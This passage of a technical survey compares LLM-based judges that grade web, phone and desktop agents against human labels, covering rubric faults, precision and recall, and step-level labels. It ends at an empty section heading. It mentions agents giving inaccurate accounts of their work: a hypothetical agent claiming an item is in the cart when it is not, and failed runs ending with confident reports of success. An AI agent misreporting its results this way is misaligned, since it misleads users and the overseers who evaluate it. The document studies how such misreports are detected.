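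Process and outcome can come apart when something outside the agent's control stops it. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. Suppose the user asked for a 500-gram box of a certain cereal to be put in the cart, and the rubric gives 4 points for finding the cereal, 2 for choosing the right size and 4 for the cart. The points in this table are invented, but they follow the verifier's rules:

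| What happens | Cereal (4) | Size (2) | Cart (4) | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent puts the right box in the cart | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | Success |
| A login wall stops the agent, and it reports this | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | Failure |
| A login wall stops the agent, and it claims the box is in the cart | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Failure |
| The agent puts a 250-gram box in the cart | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | Failure |

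In the second row, the agent gets a full process score for the cart because it had no login details and told the user about the obstacle. The outcome is still a failure, because the cart is empty. If the judge gave only one of these verdicts, a developer might try to correct an agent that had done nothing wrong, or might think that the task had been completed.

The verifier excuses failures caused by login walls, sold-out products and CAPTCHAs, but it penalizes an agent for giving up after one failed attempt. It therefore has to judge whether more effort would have helped, and the record of a run that stopped early may not show this.

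In the repository for Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, a small web agent, the released verifier by default counts a process score of 0.8 or more as a success. The agent in the last row of the table would narrowly pass on process, even though it chose the wrong size. Users can report the outcome, the process result or both as the main success rate. The default is the outcome, and the repository describes the process option as more lenient. A success rate from the Universal Verifier is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher says which option it used.

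### How rubrics fail

Every later step relies on the rubric, so a bad criterion can make the result wrong even if the model reads the screenshots perfectly. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's improvement during development. They found several recurring faults in the rubrics.

Models often invent criteria when they write rubrics. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to Spotify, which the user hadn't requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three invented criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues now instruct the model to include only what the task requires and not to grade information the user didn't ask for.

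Another fault is the cascading penalty, in which an agent loses points several times for one mistake. For example, an agent had to find the member of two boy bands with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. If the judge marks both the name and the resulting net worth wrong, the agent loses points on two criteria for the same mistake. The judge can avoid this by grading each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent believed at that point, so that the agent loses points for choosing the name but not for looking up the net worth. This makes the process score more useful for finding the faulty step, but an agent can then earn most of the points while answering the wrong question. The separate outcome score is needed to detect this, and it would in this example because the user gets the wrong man's net worth.

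Early versions of the verifier also wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, and the model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done. The finished version therefore writes the rubric before it receives the run.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice by having the judge inspect the run or the software the agent used before it writes its requirements. They argue that a model unfamiliar with an app may make false assumptions about it, such as where it stores a saved note. To keep the run from shaping the standard, they require every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction. The judge can use what it finds in the app to locate the note, but it can't make the note's location a condition of success. This rule addresses the risk that Rosset and colleagues describe, but it depends on the model following it, whereas a model that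 hasn't seen the run can't copy from it.

Research on rubrics for language models in general suggests that these faults are common. *RubricBench* (2026) rated 17.9% of model-written criteria as largely unnecessary, compared with 7.7% of human-written ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently bad rubric is worse than none. These results mostly concern written answers, so the percentages may not hold for agent runs.

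Rubrics can also omit an important criterion, so the judge passes runs that should fail. *RubricRAG* (2026) measures both invented and missing criteria by comparing a generated rubric with one written by people. It counts the generated criteria that match nothing in the human rubric, the human criteria that the model missed, and the pairs of generated criteria that nearly repeat each other, which give one requirement extra weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses attacks to look for missing criteria. It shows a model an answer that exploited a defect in a rubric and tells it to revise the criteria, keeping each one specific, self-contained and distinct from the others.

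These comparisons don't help if the rubric is clear and consistent but measures the wrong thing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this the most serious failure. An agent rubric might, for example, reward reaching the checkout page when the user wanted the order placed.

Rosset and colleagues noticed that their results varied between identical runs of the verifier because the model wrote a somewhat different rubric each time. Microsoft publishes one fixed rubric for each of the 609 web tasks in its WebTailBench set, so that every agent is judged by the same criteria. In May 2026 it had to revise the tasks and their rubrics because many tasks contained dates that had passed.

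### From separate findings to one verdict

In WebJudge, the model considers the key points together and gives a verdict without using a formula, so a reader can't tell from the result how much each key point counted. The Universal Verifier adds up points for the process score, but it also uses a model's overall judgment to decide the outcome.

Sun and colleagues use fixed rules instead. Their judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and the rules then determine the verdict:

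- If all mandatory requirements are met, the run is a success.
- If any mandatory requirement is unmet, the run is a failure.
- If none is unmet but some are unknown, the judge either abstains or falls back on an overall judgment that it made before the detailed inspection.

These rules are easy to audit, and, unlike a sum of points, they never let a completed requirement make up for a missing one.

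When a run must meet every requirement to pass, the judge's errors accumulate. Suppose a judge recognizes a fulfilled requirement 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A run that meets all five of its requirements would then pass only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring evidence from at least two separate checks before the judge can mark a requirement as unmet. If the evidence is weaker, the judge leaves the requirement as unknown, and the run may end without a verdict.

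## Tests against human labels of task success

How well a judge agrees with human labels depends heavily on which runs the researchers collected. WebJudge, for example, matched the human labels on 88% of phone runs in one study and 64% of web runs in another. The runs, the labelling rules and the share of successes all differ between studies, so a judge's agreement rate in one study is weak evidence of its agreement rate in another.

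### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench*, published in April 2025, was the first large test of this kind for web agents. It contains 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. An expert labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. The researchers tested 12 judges, which combined three designs with several underlying models.

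None of the 12 judges had an overall precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge marked as successful were failures. The best judge, GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, reached 69.8%. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where many tasks depend on images.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. On WebArena, the Claude agent's success rate was 55.1% according to the experts, 30.8% according to the rule-based checks, and 64.1% according to GPT-4o.

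The researchers sorted the judges' mistakes into four types: accepting the agent's incorrect account of what it had done, overlooking a detail of the instruction, misreading the page, and misunderstanding the purpose of an action.

Many of the failures in this collection were easy to recognize. Rosset and colleagues found that the agent ran out of steps in 707 runs, and the experts labelled 94% of these as failures. A judge could get nearly all of them right just by labelling every run that ran out of steps a failure. The other 595 runs, in which the agent stopped by itself, are a harder test because 52% of them were successes.

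Rosset and colleagues also disputed some labels. One of their experts reviewed 30 runs that the original labellers had counted as successes and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the user wanted the product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. If such labels are wrong, they make a strict judge look worse than it is, because each run it rightly fails counts as a missed success. Such labels can't explain the low precision of the 2025 judges, because a judge that passed a disputed run was counted as correct.

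Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision, mostly by being stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results for 292 of the runs, 32% of them successes. Several recent language models had 77% to 89% precision but only 35% to 65% recall. A judge in the middle of these ranges would report a success rate of about 19% when the true rate is 32%. The precision and recall figures are close to those of the old rule-based checks, although the selection of runs is different.

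The conditions of the test may have lowered recall. The judges received no screenshots, only the list of steps and a shortened text of the final page, and 92 of the runs came from VisualWebArena. The judges gave each run a probability of success, and the researchers counted 0.5 or higher as a pass. A lower threshold would pass more runs. Kev-4B, a small model built to return decisions instead of written answers, was far more lenient at the same threshold, with a recall of 88.0% and a precision of 65.3%. It had the lowest precision of the judges but the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

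### WebJudge on live websites

Xue and colleagues compared several judges on the runs of six agents on Online-Mind2Web. When the judges ran on o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs, and Pan and colleagues' single-prompt judge agreed on 79.5%. The WebVoyager judge reached 78.7%, but on only five of the agents, because the sixth writes no closing message for it to read. With GPT-4o, agreement was 83.6% for WebJudge, 79.4% for Pan and colleagues' judge and 73.9% for the WebVoyager judge.

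Xue and colleagues report agreement and success rates for WebJudge but not precision or recall on these runs. Both can be calculated, however, because the share of disagreements is the sum of false positives and false negatives, and the error in the success rate is the difference between them. With o4-mini, the judge disagreed with people on 14.3% of runs and put the success rate 3.8 points too low. About 5.3% of all runs were therefore false positives and 9.1% false negatives. The same calculation for each version of WebJudge gives:

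| Version | Agreement | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 74% | 89% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 85.7% | 85% | 77% | 9% |
| WebJudge-7B | 87.0% | 87% | 78% | 8% |

The change from GPT-4o to o4-mini raised agreement by only two points, but it turned a lenient judge into a rather strict one.

Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B, a small model that selects screenshots, on runs by three of the six agents. On the other three, the version that used WebJudge-7B averaged 86.0%, compared with 84.1% for o4-mini alone, so its lead does not come only from the agents in its training data.

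With o4-mini, WebJudge was about as reliable on a stronger agent as on a weaker one, after correcting for chance agreement. It agreed with people on 83.7% of runs by Operator and 85.3% of runs by SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. But Operator succeeded on 61% of tasks and SeeAct on 31%, so a judge would agree with people by chance more often for SeeAct. Kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.66 for Operator and 0.65 for SeeAct, calculated from the published rates.

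Run length made a larger difference. As Operator's runs got longer, agreement fell sharply for both the judge that sees only the last screenshot and the one that sees all of them. WebJudge's agreement stayed relatively high even at 80 steps, which supports its method of selecting screenshots by content.

On *AgentRewardBench*, WebJudge had a precision of 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier judge, when both used the same version of GPT-4o. Its precision was 82.0% with o4-mini, but Xue and colleagues describe this version as overly conservative, with relatively low recall.

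The results on Online-Mind2Web probably overstate WebJudge's accuracy somewhat. The same team assembled the tasks, labelled the runs and wrote the judge's prompt, so the prompt's strict rules about filters and sorting, which the other judges lacked, likely match the standard the labellers applied.

### Phone agents

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published MobileJudgeBench, the collection of 931 phone runs on which they had tested their single-prompt judge. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, two to four per run. Pairs of labellers initially agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. Successes made up 53% of the runs, so a grader that failed every run would be right 47% of the time.

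Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five backbones. The table gives the accuracy of each combination in percent:

| Method | What the judge reads | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen contents as text | 87.7 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its list of screen elements | 83.8 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
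| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against subgoals written by a model | 83.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 89.8 | 90.6 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements and a summary of steps | 89.3 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Simple prompt | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.9 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |

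The simple prompt had the highest accuracy on three backbones and was 1.2 points behind the best method on the other two. On every backbone, the gap between the top two methods was within sampling error. In 25 comparisons with the purpose-built methods, the simple prompt was significantly more accurate in 15 and never significantly less accurate. WebJudge, adapted to phones and running on GPT-5-mini, reached 87.6%, about three points below the simple prompt. WebJudge-7B, used on its own, reached 76.3%, lower than all 30 combinations in the table, apparently because its training on web runs did not prepare it for phones.

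Wang and colleagues then looked at the runs that at least four of the five purpose-built methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, of which 30 were successes the judges had marked as failures and 18 were failures they had marked as successes. With Qwen there were 78, of which 71 were failures marked as successes. Only 22 runs were in both sets.

The judges' errors also had different causes. GPT-based judges often relied on the last screen. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges failed it because the folder was no longer visible. They also failed an agent that was told to "start chatting" and opened a new conversation but didn't send a message. Qwen-based judges tended to accept partial work or overlook a condition. When a user wanted the nearest parking lot, they accepted one from the search results without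 checking its distance. In another run, they passed an agent that wrote a note with the right title and text but never saved it.

Whether a judge is lenient or strict depends on the prompt and the evidence as well as the model. GPT-5-mini looked strict in this analysis, where three of the five methods had a recall of only 62% to 75% with it. But GPT-5-mini was lenient with the simple prompt, which the analysis left out. Its recall was then 95.1% and its precision 88.3%, which means it passed about 62 failures and failed about 24 successes. Qwen was also lenient with the simple prompt, but less so than with SPA-Bench's method, where its recall was 98.2% and its precision 73.3%.

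A judge might favor agents from its own model family. Two of the five judge backbones, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had also produced some of the runs. As a judge, GPT-5-mini passed 23.3% of the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs but only 8.7% of the other agents' failed runs. This gap may reflect favoritism, or the GPT-5-mini agent's failures may be harder to notice because it was the strongest of the four agents. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the same gap for the backbones from other families and subtracted it.

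After this correction, GPT-5-mini was 2.1 points more lenient to its own family, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to +7.8, which includes zero. Qwen was 8.8 points harsher on its own family. With the simple prompt alone, GPT-5-mini was 11.0 points more lenient to its own family, but this estimate is based on only 56 failed runs and has an interval from 0.8 to 21.0. These results show no sign of a general bias toward a judge's own family, but two families are too few to rule it out for others.

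### Desktop agents and harder cases

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges, changing only the model and keeping the prompt the same. The dataset contains 1,019 agent runs on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers resolved disagreements. Each model received the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, along with the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 close behind. GPT-4o, which many judges used in 2024 and 2025, reached 81.0%, and the weakest model reached 69.4%.

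Every model's most common error was to pass a run in which the agent had not finished the task. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures by three to one across all models, but by about two to one for the strongest models.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reliance on the agent's account. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. These results show that the text matters more than the screenshots, but they don't show that the judges trusted false claims, because the text includes legitimate evidence of what the agent typed and clicked. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. Stronger evidence for their explanation is that the runs the judges got wrong often ended with a confident report of success.

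Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the labellers had disagreed. The highest accuracy on these runs was 69.7%, about the same as a grader would get by marking every run a failure, since 70% of them were failures. But Claude Opus 4.8 had some ability to tell successes from failures, as it correctly identified about 70% of each. A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because they tended to misjudge the same runs.

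*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of long desktop runs, nearly all of which look like successes. People, not agents, carried out the tasks. They wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves completing each one. The researchers then created failures by swapping the two recordings. In one case the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then finishes everything else correctly. The set has 523 matching and 850 mismatched items, with a median of 121 steps.

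A judge can't solve these items by checking whether the work looks complete. When the researchers withheld the instructions, the open model Qwen 3.6 27B rated 98.9% of the matching and mismatched recordings successful.

The main test uses the 528 items that three other models had found difficult. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures rejected, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.5, with tools for searching the recording, scored highest at 80.9%. It rejected 90.0% of the failures but passed only 71.8% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7's two rates were closer together, at 75.4% and 76.7%.

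### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested Microsoft's Universal Verifier on two sets of runs by the Fara-7B agent, which they released in April 2026 as CUAVerifierBench. In-house experts labelled the first set, 140 runs on WebTailBench. An outside company, Browserbase, supplied the labellers for the second, 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The table compares the verdicts of three judges with the outcome labels:

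| Judge | Backbone | Kappa, first set | Recall | False positive rate | Kappa, second set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 76% | 45% | 0.13 | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 56% | 10% | 0.36 | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 67% | 22% | 0.26 | 88% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 43% | 7% | 0.31 | 71% | 26% |
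| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 68% | 1% | 0.58 | 69% | 8% |

The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa on both sets and by far the lowest false positive rate, but it also marked almost a third of the successes as failures. On process labels its kappa was 0.59 and 0.43, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 for WebJudge running on o4-mini, although WebJudge returns only one verdict and was not designed to grade process. Two human labellers on the second set agreed with each other about as well as the verifier agreed with people, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for process.

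Rosset and colleagues tuned the verifier on the first set, so it is not an independent test. Over three weeks, one of them ran 32 experiments, each measuring agreement with these 140 labels, and kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The in-house experts also followed the guidelines in the verifier's prompts. The second set is a fairer test, but its labellers gave their final labels after seeing the verifier's verdicts, and kappa against their earlier labels was only 0.39.

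The second set also contains few successes. The published error rates imply about 17 among the 106 runs, so each missed success lowers recall by six points. A grader that marked every run as a failure would have matched about 84% of the labels. The Universal Verifier matched 88%, and WebJudge on o4-mini matched 64%. Because most runs were failures, the Universal Verifier's 8% false positive rate produced about 7 wrong passes alongside about 12 correct ones, so its precision was only about 62%.

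WebJudge dropped from 85.7% to 64% even though both tests used o4-mini and tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The tests differed in the agent, the labellers and the labellers' rules. WebJudge's false positive rate rose from about 9% to 40%, so the two groups of labellers may have disagreed about what counts as a failure. Fara-7B may also fail in ways that are harder for WebJudge to detect. The published results aren't enough to separate these explanations.

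### Design or backbone

Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's lead to its design. Their main evidence is that the two older judges remained far behind when they ran on the same model, GPT-5.2. A test of the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also supports this explanation. The verifier's kappa on the first set was still 0.53, higher than either older judge's with GPT-5.2.

Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A single prompt did as well as elaborate methods on their phone runs, and they write that for competitive methods, a better backbone model helps more than "engineering elaborate judge prompts".

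Their own figures support a narrower claim, that the backbone matters more than the method once the poor methods are excluded. Across all 30 combinations, the choice of method accounts for 49% of the variance in accuracy, the choice of backbone for 21%, and particular pairings of the two for the remaining 30%. The shares change to 11% for method and 49% for backbone only when Wang and colleagues leave out A3's two methods, the weakest in the table. They present this as a check on the result, since they chose which methods to drop after seeing the scores.

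Even with the simple prompt, the judge's accuracy depends heavily on how many screenshots it sees. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 83.8% when it saw only the last screenshot and 90.8% when it saw up to 48. This seven-point gain is comparable to the gap of almost nine points between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8 in *OSReward*.

The two studies also measured different things. Converted to kappa, the accuracies in the phone study range from about 0.54 to 0.82, so even its worst judge agreed with the labels better than either older judge did on Microsoft's sets. The phone runs were short, and the evidence usually fitted easily into a single prompt. Any method that showed the model the whole run could therefore do well, which left little for a more elaborate design to improve. The Universal Verifier's designers worked with longer web runs, where Xue and colleagues had already seen simpler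 judges perform worse.

But length may matter less for newer models. In *AgentHorizon*, Qwen 3.6 27B reached a balanced accuracy of 77.6% with the whole recording in one prompt, not far below the best result with tools.

The results also depend on which judges each study compared. WebJudge is the only elaborate judge in both studies, and in both it lost to a simpler judge running on the same model. It lost to the simple prompt on phones and to the WebVoyager judge on both of Microsoft's sets, where each ran on GPT-5.2. Extra stages therefore do not by themselves make a judge better. But the WebVoyager judge does not represent good simple judges well, because it doesn't receive the agent's actions, and in *OSReward* removing the record of actions and reasoning was the most damaging change. Rosset and colleagues did not test a single prompt with both actions and screenshots, and Wang and colleagues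 did not test the Universal Verifier.

Some of the verifier's advantage probably comes from its rules about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues attribute their largest gains to general principles, such as separating trivial faults from serious ones. The labellers of the first set worked from the same principles, but the older judges were not given them. A single prompt could include these rules too, but neither study tests whether a judge with such a prompt would match the Universal Verifier. If it did, the verifier's many separate model calls would be hard to justify.

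The claim that the verifier's design explains its low false positive rate is even weaker. In one experiment, the verifier passed none of the failures in the first set when it used GPT-5.2. The same design passed 17% of them with GPT-5.1 and 36% with GPT-4o. The WebVoyager judge's false positive rate also fell from 45% to 10% when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o. The verifier's design raised overall agreement with people, but a near-zero false positive rate also required a strict model.

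In *AgentHorizon*, tools for searching the recording raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B from 77.6% to 70.4%. Lù and colleagues warn that the versions with and without tools differ in several ways, so the tools may not be the only cause. Still, these opposite results are a reason not to assume that what holds for one model holds for another.

The results suggest that a judge needs to be given the relevant parts of the whole run and the standard it should apply. Beyond that, using a stronger model improves a judge more dependably than adding stages, at least for short runs. For long web runs, the Universal Verifier has the best published results of the judges compared on CUAVerifierBench, but its tests don't show which of its parts are necessary.

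### Limits of human labels

Labellers usually see the same record as the judge, so they can make the same mistakes. If a confirmation page appears but the shop never registers the order, a person and a judge will both pass the run, and their agreement will count in the judge's favor. AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, checks success with code that inspects the device itself. Wang and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and found that this code disagreed with them on 5.4% of the AndroidWorld runs. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the code, but in others the labellers may have passed runs that only looked successful on the screen.

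Labels also depend on rules that differ from study to study. Sun and colleagues fail an agent that gives the right answer without having found or checked it in the software. Rosset and colleagues can pass an agent that stops just before a purchase. Wang and colleagues' labellers accepted an open conversation window as the start of a chat. A judge that always applies the same standard will score well where the labelling rules match it, so its accuracy in one collection doesn't show whether it would follow another evaluator's rules.

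The samples are too small to measure rare errors. The first set of CUAVerifierBench has about 59 failures. Even if a judge marks none of them as successes, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 5%. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but a developer who uses the judge to filter a million runs, half of them failures, could end up keeping 25,000 failed runs as successes.

A collection also covers only certain agents at a certain time. In most of the failed runs in *AgentRewardBench*, the agent ran out of steps. Today's agents finish far more of their tasks, and their remaining failures may look more like the pentagon example in *AgentHorizon*, where everything except one requirement is right. But people made the recordings in *AgentHorizon* and the researchers created the mismatches, so it is not a sample of agent failures either. It leaves out crashes, loops and gradual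 drift from the goal, and Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent labellers would agree.

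## Tests against human labels of steps, failures and safety

A label of success or failure covers a whole run, but a developer fixing an agent also needs to know which steps went wrong, and a company deploying one needs to know whether it did any harm along the way. Several groups have therefore asked people to label how agents behaved during a run, and compared judges with those labels. The judges come close to people on questions whose answers are visible in the record, such as whether the agent has finished part of the task, but do much worse on questions that depend on what else could have happened, such as whether a wrong step caused the agent to fail.

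### Why steps are harder to label than outcomes

The outcome of a run doesn't show which of its steps were correct. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents as correct, neutral or wrong. On customer-service tasks, people rated 8% of the steps in successful runs as wrong and 47% of the steps in failed runs as correct.

An agent can also recover from a bad step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,518 runs on coding, terminal and bioinformatics tasks and had people mark the first mistake, if any, in each run. A step counts as a mistake if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that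 contained such a mistake.

When an agent doesn't recover, the cause may come well before the end of the run. In 84.1% of the failed coding and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

Researchers also use different rules for deciding which step to blame. Suppose a user wants a 500-gram box of cereal, but the agent selects the 250-gram box, puts it in the cart and places the order. Rahman and colleagues would mark the selection as the first mistake. Fan and colleagues would mark all three steps as wrong, because their rule carries a mistake over to every later step that depends on it until the agent corrects it. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, a tool that looks for the first step from which the run cannot recover. Here that step is placing the order,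 since the agent could have changed the cart until then. A judge that names the selection would therefore be right under Rahman and colleagues' rule but wrong under AgentRx's.

Exploration causes further disagreement, because an agent that doesn't know a website has to try things, and some of them will fail. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), labellers treated a first attempt as legitimate exploration. They discussed unclear cases, such as failures that either the agent's reasoning or an uninformative tool reply could have caused, until they agreed.

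### Subgoals and progress in OSWorld-Pro

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, made step labels more definite by splitting each task into subgoals. The benchmark has 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. A language model proposed the subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. For each step of a run, an annotator then answered up to four questions:

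- Which subgoal does the step target?
- Is that subgoal feasible? (It may require a menu option that doesn't exist.)
- Does the step make progress on the subgoal?
- Does the step complete the subgoal?

The labelling took more than 5,000 hours of work and produced 67,264 labels. A reviewer also labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers, so the results show how closely two people agree.

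The judge received a whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and answered the same questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored it by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (precision and recall combined) for "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. This matters for feasibility, because people marked the subgoal as infeasible in only 15.3% of cases. A judge that always answered "feasible" would be right about 85% of the time but have a Macro-F1 of only about 46%.

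The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

| Question | Kappa between two people | Macro-F1, second person | Macro-F1, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.99 | 98.4% | 97.0% |
| Feasible | 0.85 | 91.6% | 61.9% |
| Makes progress | 0.87 | 94.1% | 74.7% |
| Completes the subgoal | 0.94 | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The judge did nearly as well as a second person at identifying a step's purpose and whether the step completed a subgoal. It did far worse on feasibility and progress. Its scores for progress and subgoal completion may be too high, because they exclude steps where it had answered an earlier question wrongly.

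People also agreed least on feasibility and progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that these questions are more subjective. For example, if a step adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, either answer about progress is defensible. But kappa between two people was still about 0.85 or more on both questions, so subjectivity explains only a small part of the judge's shortfall.

The judge rated subgoals as feasible too often. It called them infeasible in 5.1% of cases, a third as often as people did. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning switched off, the same model called subgoals infeasible in 9.7% of cases, and its Macro-F1 for feasibility was 67.5%.

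The judge came much closer to human performance at coarser levels. It was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a person. Picking the wrong step as the one that completed a subgoal counts as an error at the step level but not at the subgoal level. At the task level, a subgoal wrongly counted as completed can also cancel out one wrongly counted as missed.

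Wang, Zhang and colleagues then used this judge to score 14 agents by the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. They took feasibility from the human labels because the judge is least accurate at assessing it. But one error about a subgoal can change the result of a whole task. If errors were independent, a judge that labels 94.1% of subgoals correctly would get all nine subgoals of a task right only 58% of the time, and a second person would do so 67% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult runs, and some don't change the result, so the scores are probably more accurate than this suggests, but agreement on subgoals doesn't measure their accuracy directly.

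The benchmark's findings about individual actions are less certain, because they depend on the judge's progress labels. For example, the judge labeled 74% of Claude Opus 4.8's dragging and pointer movements as making progress, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.7. A difference this large may well be real, but the judge's errors could easily produce a difference of a few points.

In *AgentProcessBench*, two experts gave a step the same label 89.1% of the time (kappa 0.77). Three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. The models' scores may be too high, because the experts could see the models' labels while they worked. Fan and colleagues also tested 20 models as judges and found that they tended to give positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

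### Finding every error in a run

TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, asks a judge to list all the errors in a run. Experts marked the errors in 148 runs and recorded the location, category and impact of each. In 117 of the runs, a group of research agents answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. The other 31 are coding runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, counted an average of four labelled errors per run.

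The best model in the original TRAIL study scored 11%. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that their judges located 86% of the errors in a sample of the GAIA runs. These numbers are not comparable. TRAIL's strictest measure, as *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it, is the share of a judge's reported errors that match a human label in both location and category. The 86% is the share of human-labelled errors that the judges found and located correctly, regardless of any other errors they reported.

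Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, made a fairer comparison. They wrote separate judge prompts for different kinds of failure in an agent's goals, plans and actions. Six of these judges, all running on the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, looked for poor plans, departures from the plan, badly chosen tools, faulty tool calls, inconsistent reasoning and wasted effort. Jia and colleagues developed the prompts on about half of the 117 runs and tested them on the other 59, which contain 281 labelled errors. People checked whether the judges had found each error.

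Together, the specialized judges found 95% of the errors and located 86%. TRAIL's own single-prompt judge found 55% and located 49%, even when given a description of how the agents worked together. It found at most 30% of the low-impact errors and 44% of the medium-impact ones, while the specialized judges found 81% and 97%.

Using six judges increases the chance of both finding an error and raising a false alarm. The published precision figures, which range from 37% for poor plans to 88% for faulty tool calls, don't establish how often false alarms occur, because the results for all six judges are consistent with a calculation that covers only the 281 labelled errors. The judge of tool calls, for example, caught 124 of the 128 errors in its category and 17 from other categories, so its precision was 124/141, or 88%. A complaint about a step with no error would not affect this figure. Jia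 and colleagues also found that some of the judges' extra complaints identified genuine errors that TRAIL's experts had missed, so counting every unmatched complaint as a false alarm would overstate the number of false alarms.

The results also depend on whether a person or a language model decides that a judge has found an error. When Jia and colleagues replaced the human checkers with a language model, the share of tool-call errors counted as found fell from 96.9% to 78.6% for the same prompts.

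Jia and colleagues also had people score each run on the same six dimensions, using a three-point scale. The judges matched these scores 73% of the time on average. The judge of wasted effort matched only 36% of the time, although it was the most consistent of the six when it scored the same runs repeatedly (0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Jia's team thinks it lowered scores for errors unrelated to efficiency.

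### Naming the step that caused the failure

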